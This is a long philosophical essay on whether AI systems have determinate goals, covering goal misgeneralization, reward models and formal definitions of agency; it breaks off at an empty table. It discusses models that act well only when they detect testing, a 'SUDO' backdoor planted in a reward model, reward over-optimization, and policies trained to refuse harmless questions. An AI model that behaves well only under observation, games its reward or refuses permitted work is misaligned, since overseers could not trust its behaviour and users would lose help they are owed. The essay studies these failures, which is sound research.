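Simon Blackburn defends the appeal to dispositions by comparing people to glass. A glass is disposed to break if struck on a planet near Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there intact. Similarly, you may be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers even though you would die before you could finish. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would still be the same kind of object on the other planet, whereas you would need a brain the size of the universe to add the numbers. What you could do with such a brain doesn't show what you have the potential to do, just as you don't have the potential to be world chess champion merely because you would beat Magnus Carlsen with that brain.

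Boghossian's reply has less force against the corridor program. The same program can run on a computer with more memory, so it is reasonable to ask what it would do there. The sceptic can still answer as Kripke did when he considered machines. Real machines break down, and whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program its designer meant it to run.

Jared Warren tries to account for mistakes by counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, when a person is sober, rested and clear-headed. Critics object that a clear-headed person could still mean something like quus and consistently make mistakes in applying it. To rule this out, we would have to assume that the person means plus in normal situations, which is what we were trying to explain.

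Other philosophers hold that meaning plus is a basic fact about a person, which can't be explained in other terms. Kripke called this desperate, because it leaves the fact mysterious. Boghossian is more sympathetic, at least about thoughts. Even if this view is right about people, it gives an auditor no way to find out which basic facts hold of a network. Lewis's appeal to naturalness is more useful, since it counts against any goal that changes at 10¹⁰⁰ squares, but it doesn't help much in choosing between coins and walls as the goal.

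Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that no such fact exists but keeps the practice of talking about meaning. We say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, and this is useful when we want to buy five apples from him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that this practice has its own rule about when to say that Jones means addition. According to the objection, if no facts determine what accords with a rule, nobody can follow that one either.

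Someone who is sceptical only about the goals of AI systems can avoid this objection by accepting that people mean things. But they then need an argument that applies to AI systems and not to people.

### Can any test show what a model has learned?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks there is one. In an opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), Arvan argues as follows:

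1. A language model could meet an unlimited number of situations, and researchers can test only a tiny share of them. No safety test has covered a model that really has power over humanity.
2. Compare "tell humans the truth" with "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity at exactly midnight on January 1, 2026, then lie to achieve my goals". All the evidence before that date fits both.
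3. There are infinitely many such rivals, so no test can reliably show which function the model has learned. Research into its inner workings doesn't help, because it also relies on evidence from a limited range of conditions.

The date has passed without a takeover, but a later one would serve Arvan just as well.

But the same argument works against everything we have learned from experience. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats underdetermination as a feature of all inference from finite evidence. A forum question on LessWrong, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, points out that everything we have observed is compatible with gravity stopping next year. Likewise, a friend's honesty so far is compatible with a plan to start lying in 2030. Arvan recommends controlling AI as we control people, through police, armies and social practices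 that deter bad behaviour. But we trust deterrence because it has worked before, and that record is also compatible with its failing next year.

A reply to the forum question describes engineers who solved a problem of this shape. In 1994 Intel recalled its Pentium processors because of a flaw in how they divided numbers, at a cost of $475 million. Nobody could test every possible division in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. According to the reply, it has not had another major recall over a design error since. This shows that an infinite number of untested cases needn't prevent justified confidence. It is less encouraging for AI systems, because mathematicians can define division exactly and nobody has a comparable definition of being helpful. (The commenter doesn't claim that any existing tool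 would do the same for AI.)

The number of rivals is also a poor guide to how likely they are. Suppose a network has ten yes-or-no inputs, which allow 1,024 combinations, and trains on half of these. About 10¹⁵⁴ functions fit the training data perfectly, and only about three in a million of them get even 60% of the other half right. If training chose among them at random, networks would hardly ever generalise, but they often do when the true rule is simple. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), modern networks are strongly biased towards simple functions.

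That makes Arvan's midnight liar less likely, but simplicity doesn't guarantee good behaviour. For example, "go right" was at least as simple as "get the coin". *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a shortcut that satisfies most of the training data can be much simpler than the values the data express. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any method of prediction amounts to a preference for simplicity by some measure, so the preference isn't neutral.

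Arvan has a better argument, which doesn't depend on infinity. A language model may be able to tell when researchers are testing it, and a model with bad aims would have a reason to behave well until the test was over. "Behave well when watched" isn't a contrived rule for such a model, as it would be for gravity, which doesn't change when physicists measure it. This is a good reason to distrust some tests of some models, but it doesn't show that no test could be informative. Researchers can also investigate whether a model can recognise tests.

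### This cheese, any cheese or no cheese

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard reach a sceptical conclusion with a different argument in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They take MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid, and ask what its goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. We also don't know which part it would go for if we separated the cheese from its proteins. Any goal that we describe with a list of conditions has a rival with one more condition, as winning a tennis match has the rival of winning it in under an hour. Rajcic and Søgaard call this the problem of *granularity*, and doubt that anyone can solve it outside toy examples.

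We can answer many of these questions by experiment. If we swap the cheese for another piece and the mouse still pursues it, the mouse wasn't after that particular piece. So our uncertainty about granularity comes partly from missing evidence. But some questions may have no answer, such as whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy a goal of obtaining it, which Rajcic and Søgaard ask. No fact about a mouse seems to settle that.

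They also test the formal measure of goal-directedness on some odd cases. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting cheese and wandering at random is as good as the best strategy. They object that any agent would then count as directed at anything beyond its influence. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so the best strategy again looks the same as random movement.

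These cases are weaker objections than they may seem. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, which means that its behaviour provides no evidence of that goal. That is the right result for a mouse in an empty grid, even if the mouse wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. That is true only in the sense that all behaviour does equally well when none of it can affect whether the mouse gets the cheese.

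In the black hole example, the mouse's score depends on what we count as the outcome. If only ending up in the hole matters, the mouse scores zero because it can't affect the result, but it can score higher if arriving sooner counts as better and some routes are shorter. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal an objective property of it. They seem right about the first point, but once we have chosen the outcomes, how well the model fits is a fact about the system, and people who made the same choice would have to agree on it.

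The measure is harder to apply when there are two mice. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it too. The standard single-agent formalism does not model this reasoning, and the methods that do quickly come to require too much computation. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore suggest watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead of trying to measure their goals.

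### Looking for goals in raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They made sure a straight line could separate the groups, so that every network could learn its task. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither type of probe did better than chance on networks it hadn't seen.

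They take this to show that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. They admit that the probes' inductive biases may explain the result.

The weights must contain some information about the task, since they determine everything the network does. Someone with samples from both tasks could run each network on them and see which task's samples it sorted correctly, at least if the tasks call for different answers. Identifying the task with a probe that reads a list of weights is much harder, because two networks that do the same thing can have quite different lists. In a network with a hidden layer, for example, one can reorder the hidden units, or double the weights going into a linear unit and halve those coming out, without changing any output.

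A useful control would be to test whether the same probes can predict from the weights how each network classifies one fixed point, since the weights determine that answer. If the probes failed at this too, their failure to identify the task would be no evidence about goals. Sorting points also may not be a goal, since on Butlin's account a classifier has a function but no goals.

Researchers have had more success studying a network's activity while it runs. Mini and colleagues found channels that tracked cheese this way, and Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban agent's plans. So the experiment is stronger evidence that raw weights are a poor place to look than that there is nothing to find.

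Examining a network's internal activity can still leave more than one explanation of what it is doing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exactly one of A and B is true". A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wrote down two candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. A group counted as a match only if changing its neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places. The researchers suggest that this ambiguity could be acceptable if we only want an explanation to help us predict and control the network.

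### Harmless and dangerous indeterminacy

We can therefore tolerate more than one right answer for some purposes, as Bergman does for the frog. For a goal, the indeterminacy is harmless if the candidate goals never call for acts that differ in ways that matter, but it may be dangerous if they do.

| Candidate goals | When they call for different acts | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese, or undetached parts of cheese | Never | Yes |
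| The right-hand end, or the right-hand end up to 10¹⁰⁰ squares | Only in corridors that no computer can handle | Yes |
| A reward function, or a potential-shaped version of it | After a change in discount rate, for example | Until someone reuses it elsewhere |
| This cheese, or any cheese | When someone swaps the cheese | Usually |
| The coin, or the end of the level | When the coin is elsewhere | No |
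| The truth, or what the evaluator will accept | When the evaluator is wrong | No |

Kripke's and Quine's examples mostly belong at the top of the table. They may well show that no goal is perfectly determinate, but nobody needs to delay the release of an AI system because its goal might be undetached parts of cheese rather than cheese. The cases at the bottom would worry a developer even if every philosopher agreed that there was a right answer, because the developer might not know what it was.

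The danger of an indeterminate goal comes from people relying on a description of it. The CoinRun agent's weights determine what it will do when the coin moves, whether or not they determine what it wants. But a developer who assumes its goal is "get the coin" may put the agent somewhere it can do damage. Denying that the agent has any goal doesn't make it safer. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, notes that a superintelligent system that behaves as if it valued paperclips above everything is no less dangerous if philosophers decide that it has no genuine values.

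Harmless ambiguity can also become dangerous when a system gains new abilities. A mouse in a grid can't buy anything, so it makes no difference whether its goal is to eat cheese or to own it. But an agent with the same ambiguous goal and a bank account might buy and stockpile large amounts of cheese.

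## What a reward model's score is about

A language model that learns from human feedback usually gets its reward from a reward model. The reward model is also a trained network, so the same questions about content apply to it. We need to know what a high score means to know what training rewarded the language model for.

### Training on comparisons

Developers usually start from a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which response in each pair they prefer. For a prompt x and responses a and b, the *Bradley–Terry* formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

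P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When a rater picks a over b, the update raises a's score relative to b's, and by more if the model had scored b higher.

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a rater prefers a. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability. More generally, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same amount C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x doesn't change how well the model fits the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a response is neutral, and a poem that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores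 3 on another.

Training a reward model on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is accurate, fixes the zero point of its score. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons would also fix it if they were varied enough, for example by including comparisons between a piece of behaviour and doing nothing, and if raters chose exactly as the formula assumes.

The size of the gap between two scores is meaningful only because the formula assumes that raters choose the worse response more often when the two are close in quality. If raters never made mistakes, even unlimited comparisons would reveal little more than the order of the responses.

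A gap of 1 could mean that everyone slightly prefers a and sometimes chooses b by mistake, or that 73% of people firmly prefer a and the rest firmly prefer b. Full agreement produces a large gap and an even split produces none, so *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) seems to go too far in arguing that a model trained on pooled choices can't distinguish them. But such a model can't distinguish an even split from everyone being indifferent.

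### When the missing zero matters

In the most common kind of training, the missing zero is harmless. Developers tune a language model towards high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this process as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

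where π₀ is the original model, β controls how strongly the scores count, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to every score multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(β C(x)), so it cancels. If the original model was equally likely to give either of two responses and β = 1, scores of 2 and 1 lead to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 102 and 101.

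Combining reward models is less safe. Suppose one model gives a and b scores of 2 and 1, and a second gives them 10 and 13. A cautious developer might take the lower of the two scores for each response, which gives 2 for a and 1 for b, so a wins. Now subtract 20 from both of the second model's scores, which fits the comparisons just as well. The lower scores become −10 and −7, and b wins. (Averaging the models avoids this problem, because the shift affects both responses equally.)

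Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero. This is a convention, like measuring heights from sea level. It makes different models easier to combine, but scores will still be centred on zero for a prompt where every response is terrible.

The missing zero also matters if developers keep only responses that score above some threshold, since responses to prompts with a high C(x) will pass more often. In a long conversation, an assistant that is scored on each reply and can influence what the user asks next could learn to steer towards prompts with a high C(x), because this raises its total score. Potential shaping wouldn't create this incentive, because its later terms cancel the earlier ones.

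### Several contents for the same score

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model at OpenAI that scores web pages. The model learned from people's comparisons of how pages looked. In one case, it preferred the better laid-out of two pages with the same content, even though that page had broken buttons. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the score is about.

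| What the higher score might mean | Was the reward model right? |
|---|---|
| These raters would choose this page | Probably, since they were judging looks |
| They would choose it on reflection | Probably not, if they tried the buttons |
| This page is better | No, if people need the buttons |
| This page has a more polished layout | Yes |

Length plays the same role for written answers as layout does here. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, "longer" and "better" will rank many of the training pairs the same way. All of these possible meanings of the score must be comparative, because Bradley–Terry training provides no basis for a score that means "good" rather than "better than the alternative".

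Teleosemantics makes the raters' choices a strong candidate for what the score is about. During training, a score helped only to the extent that it predicted a recorded choice. On Millikan's theory, it therefore means something like "these raters would choose this one". On Neander's theory, it could be about layout, if training favoured the network for responding to layout. But developers may also try several reward models and keep the one that produces the best assistant. The chosen model's history would then include selection for what the developers wanted, so Millikan's theory could give its score a different content even though its weights hadn't changed.

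Sabotage makes it harder to accept that training history determines whether a reward model's scores are correct. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests a reward model that researchers had poisoned by altering 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word reversed 92.5% of the preferences that the model had initially got right on one dataset and 96.9% on another. If training history sets the standard, these reversals are correct, because training selected for them. But someone who downloaded the model without knowing about the sabotage would call them errors.

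An interpretationist would look for the description that best predicts the scores. Sodhi and colleagues automated this search. They trained a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, and rewarded it when a second model, grading with the rubric, agreed with the reward model. They did this for two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, and gave credit for them even if a response had "minor inaccuracies". The rubric for the second put more weight on accuracy and following instructions.

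The two groups had also judged different prompts and responses, so their tastes may not explain the whole difference. For ordinary users, the rubrics agreed with the reward model on only about 76% of held-out pairs. That is enough to show a tendency, but an interpretation that nobody has written down could fit better.

### Describing a response or directing a policy

So far we have treated a score as a description of a response, but training also uses it as something like an instruction. Millikan argues that some simple signals both describe and instruct. When a hen makes her food call, she tells her chicks that there is food nearby and also tells them to come. Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

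A reward model's score can be read as both a description and an instruction. As a description, a higher score for response a than for response b might mean that raters would prefer a, which could be false. As an instruction to the training algorithm, it means "make a more likely relative to b", which the algorithm can follow well or badly but which can't be false. Developers who use a reward model only to compare finished systems rely on the description. The algorithm that tunes a policy responds to the score in the same way whether or not the description is true.

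A reward model's score still needs to be accurate if we treat it as an instruction. Chicks come when the hen calls because there has usually been food when she called. Similarly, developers have a reason to follow the scores only if high-scoring responses are usually better in some way they care about. Training can break this connection by moving the policy towards responses that score highly but aren't better. The score is then false as a description of those responses, but it still functions as an instruction to produce more of them.

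### The same comparisons, different reward models

Raters' choices don't determine how a reward model will score new responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These models were about equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries and on helpful answers. Tuning a policy towards one reward model increased the disagreement.

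Later work shows that some of these differences are systematic. Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom".

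To see whether more data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting models. The two reward models differed in how they ranked words about relationships and words about individual achievement. With about 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that wasn't enough for the gap between either model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also found that changing only the starting model had a large effect on performance.

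A small set of comparisons can also change how a reward model scores answers well outside their subject. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which harmful advice beat sound advice. These models then preferred harmful answers on general questions too, while models trained on a harmless control set did not. The first group had therefore learned something broader than a preference for what won in those 1,000 pairs.

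Raw scores can exaggerate the differences between reward models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave very different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may arise because the scores have no fixed zero point, so two models can score an answer differently but rate it the same relative to every alternative.

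We can also learn little from the sign of a reward model's score alone. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that one reward model gave positive scores to refusals of harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second gave the same refusals negative scores. The better evidence is that policies tuned towards the first model learned to refuse such questions, so that model must have ranked refusing above at least some of the alternatives.

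The interpretation of this divergence depends on the theory of content. If the raters' choices determine a score's content, the scores from Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models are all predictions of the same thing, and some are less accurate on unfamiliar responses. If the network's inner workings determine the content, the models' scores may be about different things that happened to coincide in the training data.

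### Features inside the score

Researchers often investigate those inner workings with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent another network's activity as a combination of features, using only a few at a time from a large set. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder features, Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is how active a feature is and wᵢ is its weight. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy. Changing the weights of safety-related features changed the scores in the expected way. This shows how a feature affects the score, but the feature's label is an interpretation,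 because it comes from another language model's summary of example texts.

In *SteerRM* (2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues used the same tool to measure the influence of formatting. They wrote 500 pairs of responses that differed only in whether they used formatting such as bold type and lists, and found the ten internal features that responded most consistently to the difference. On benchmark questions where the wrong answer had the better formatting, the six reward models they tested chose the right answer only 34% to 54% of the time.

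| Which answer had the better formatting? | Average accuracy before | After switching off the ten features |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The right one | 88.1% | 83.0% |

The edit changed accuracy most where formatting differed, which is good evidence that these features influence the score through formatting. But the models still did about 20 points worse when the wrong answer had better formatting than when formatting was equal, so formatting probably still mattered a good deal. The models were correct about three-quarters of the time when formatting didn't help them, so they weren't scoring formatting alone.

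There is also some evidence of features closer to truth. *SparseRM* (2025) found that, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether statements were correct. But such findings can be fragile. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty replicating features that an earlier study had found in preference data, and many of its own features overlapped so much that they received nearly identical labels.

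*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, from May 2026, tests whether preferences survive changes that shouldn't matter. The researchers repeatedly reworded both responses in a pair, targeting the words that most affected the reward model's score, until its preference reversed or they ran out of attempts. Across four reward models and two datasets, this reversed 28% to 64% of the initially correct preferences. In another test, they added a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one, which reversed 24% to 99%. The 99% covers relatively few pairs, because that model had initially been right on only 14.4% of them.

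Calling these reversals errors assumes that people's preferences would have stayed the same. The study's definition of instability includes this assumption by referring to a "true implicit human reward function". The assumption is plausible for careful rewording, but less plausible for the added text, which included "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading." A person who read that warning might reasonably prefer the other response, especially if they couldn't check the facts.

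The internal evidence is easier to interpret. On one dataset, a classifier using sparse-autoencoder features distinguished the original pairs from reworded pairs that had reversed a preference with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% using the network's raw activity. When a different language model did the rewording, accuracy for one reward model fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, so the classifier had partly learned the first language model's style. A trained correction restored 81% to 100% of the preferences reversed by added text, but only 21% to 82% of those reversed by rewording. The features helped the correction restore preferences, but the dataset's labels determined which ones to restore.

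### Over-optimization and the "gold" score

*Reward over-optimization* occurs when a policy's scores from a reward model keep rising while its responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses, then tuned policies to raise the smaller models' scores. With enough tuning, the gold score began to fall while the smaller model's score kept rising.

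The smaller model's high scores were mistaken in a clear sense, because the researchers had stipulated that the gold model was right. Other studies also stipulate which scores are correct. Banerjee and colleagues used another reward model as the "true" one in some experiments. In others, they asked a language model for the range of scores a diverse population might give a text's aesthetic value, and took the midpoint as the truth. This lets them test a training method, but nobody would think the midpoint of a language model's guess is what makes a text beautiful.

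Stipulation also allows proofs about combining reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging many reward models removes their independent errors, but the policy still follows any bias they share. Eisenstein and colleagues had already seen this in practice. They tuned policies towards the average of five reward models, and about half of the helpful answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All five models rewarded these changes, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the problem.

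With real human preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues had no gold model, so they used two substitutes, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and a separate language model prompted to choose the better response. They measured more over-optimization with the language model than with the larger reward model. The larger reward model may have shared the errors of the models it was used to evaluate, but preferring the language model as a judge already assumes something about what the scores should have matched.

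In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each of which suggests a different replacement for the gold model. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about either the facts or what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave.

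| Role of the raters | What the score should match | What disagreement between raters means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | What the designers would say | Someone has misjudged the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | The range of views in the community | The community may be divided |
| Authority | What a representative group would decide | The group needs a fair way to settle it |

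The wording of the question can favour one of these roles. Raters who are asked "Which best fits company policy?" are meant to think like the designers. If they are instead addressed as representatives of their community and asked how much helpfulness should count against harmfulness, they are invited to decide for themselves. Coyne thinks that a single rater has no authority merely by being a rater, and that the group has authority only if it is representative and the designers have agreed to be bound by it.

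The roles also affect whether a score describes something or directs what designers do. Evidence gives designers a reason to believe something, such as that a response is harmful, and leaves them to decide what to do about it. A decision by a group with authority gives designers a reason to act even if they disagree. But a reward model only predicts such decisions, so even if the group's decision settles the matter, the model can be wrong about what the group would decide.

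One way to test for over-optimization is to show the original raters the tuned policy's new responses and ask which they prefer. If they reject the responses that score highest, the reward model has failed to predict their choices. The test works less well when the raters share the reward model's weakness. For example, raters who like confident answers may keep choosing them even when they are wrong, and the reward model would still predict those choices accurately.

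To call that score mistaken, we need a standard other than the raters' actual choices. Sodhi and colleagues appeal to such a standard when they write that "human preferences are not automatically human intent". So do researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, who report that a leading reward model "often mistakenly favors" answers with invented content. Truth is a good standard for judging invented content, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two poems. For poems, we might ask what the raters would choose on reflection, but that could depend on how long they reflect and whom they talk to first. Unless we specify those conditions, there may be no single correct answer to compare the score with.

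## A wrong goal or a failed pursuit of the right one

The theories of content disagree about what went wrong when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. The agent may have had another goal, such as getting to the end of the level, or it may have had the right goal and failed to recognise the coin.

Researchers use both descriptions. In the final version of their CoinRun paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as pursuing the wrong goal, but their first example is an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which suggests a failed pursuit of the right one.

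### The verdicts

| What fixes the goal | The agent's goal | Wrong goal or failed pursuit? |
|---|---|---|
| History: what had to happen for past behaviour to succeed (Millikan, Papineau) | Getting the coin | Failed pursuit, because it wrongly took the coin to be at the end |
| History: what the network learned to respond to (Neander) | Not settled, since the theory is about perception | No verdict, though it registered the end of the level correctly |
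| History: the feedback that learning worked to increase (Butlin) | Reward | Failed pursuit |
| The best interpretation of its behaviour | Going right | Wrong goal |
| Use inside the network | Whatever its inner search aims at, if it has one | Depends on the network; a mere habit involves no goal at all |
| The designers' intentions | Getting the coin | Failed pursuit |
| Nothing | Indeterminate between the coin and the end | Neither |

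Two of the history-based verdicts are awkward for anyone who uses the term "goal misgeneralization". By definition, it happens after training that rewarded the intended goal. If a system's goal is whatever training rewarded, then correct rewards always produce the correct goal, and no system can misgeneralize in this sense. Every supposed case becomes a malfunction, in which the system fails to do what training selected it to do. (The view based on designers' intentions has the same consequence.)

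A system can malfunction in this sense without being broken. A compass next to a magnet is intact but fails to point north. Similarly, the CoinRun network works just as it did in training, and only its surroundings have changed.

"Malfunction" is a reasonable term for the failure, but it covers two importantly different cases. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent malfunctioned in this sense both when it got stuck and when it competently followed a misleading partner. Only the second kind of failure could be dangerous in a powerful system. A teleosemanticist can add that some malfunctions are more orderly than others, but describing that order means saying what the behaviour is directed at, and most people use the word "goal" for exactly that purpose.

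A better reply places the goal earlier in the chain of effects that led to reward. Langosco and colleagues compare proxy goals to people's desire for food, which evolution favoured because it led to descendants. Similarly, the agent that collected too many keys could have wanted keys, and the CoinRun agent could have wanted to reach the end of the level. A history-based theory can therefore allow for wrong goals, but this reopens the dispute about which effect in the chain is the goal.

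### Two formal definitions

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's distinction between mechanical and intentional explanations into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, given only a record of what it did.

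Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralization on this. For a record τ of a system's moves, they compare

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The first sum is over possible reward functions R, where η(R) is the probability the observer assigns to R before seeing the record, and p(τ | R) is the probability of the record if the system were pursuing R. The second sum is the same, but over fixed rules d. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in new situations, it earns little reward and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

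They tried this in a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. One policy kept going to the square where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. Its probability of being an agent was 0.067, so its failure was one of capability.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model's behaviour *consistent with* a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there. They call the model *capable* of a task if it would need little further tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with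 some other goal and not with the intended one.

Suppose an agent whose goal is the coin faces a level where the coin is sealed behind a wall, and it pushes at the nearest point of the wall until the level ends. Read literally, Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent gets no reward but looks goal-directed. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't, because it requires that the agent be capable of the intended behaviour, and no amount of tuning would get it through the wall.

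Both definitions assume an interpretationist theory of goals. Shah and colleagues cite Dennett's intentional stance as their inspiration, and Langosco and colleagues take it from Orseau and colleagues. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), that stance roughly implies that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett's own discussion of real patterns suggests a less extreme view, and the definitions require only that some descriptions fit behaviour better than others.

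Both definitions also refer to the designers' intentions, but only to determine what counts as a bad result. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, provided the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same choices would have been a success.

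Whether the CoinRun agent had the wrong goal all along depends on how goals are defined. Shah and colleagues attribute goals relative to a setting, so in training the agent had two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. After the coin moved, it had only the second, although its weights hadn't changed. Langosco and colleagues instead compute how probable each reward function is given the agent's behaviour, so its behaviour in the new levels can count as evidence about a goal it already had.

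The result of that calculation depends heavily on the priors. If an observer gives a high prior to the simple rule "press right and jump over obstacles", the CoinRun agent may count as a device, in which case it has no goal to misgeneralize. A high prior on the goal of doing exactly what the policy does would instead favour counting it as an agent. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because there are usually many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

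Neither definition distinguishes a wrong goal from a false belief. The CoinRun agent earns little reward and looks goal-directed whether it wants to reach the end of the level or wants the coin and expects to find it there. This limitation may be acceptable if we only want to know whether the system will do harm.

### Consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects

If the CoinRun agent's failure were just confusion, we might expect similar agents to choose erratically when they meet things they weren't trained on. Brown and Young's experiments with 108 maze agents test this. They trained 12 agents on one kind of object each, such as a red cross, and made the other 96 by training copies of these on a second object.

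The pairs of objects in the tests included a new colour and two new shapes, and each agent saw every pair 100 times. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two such objects, so an agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The agents were mostly consistent, so a single score for each object could predict 89.73% of held-out choices. This figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes pairs where the agent had almost no preference.

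The preferences also depended on training history. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red things, but one trained on red diamonds put more weight on red. Early goals persisted after training on a new one. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue things and diamonds more strongly than an agent trained only on red crosses did. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but never valued crosses much.

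Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an agent's goals are a few numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features. In a simplified version, all the numbers start at 0, and training on an object raises the numbers for its two features equally until they add up to a target, say 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
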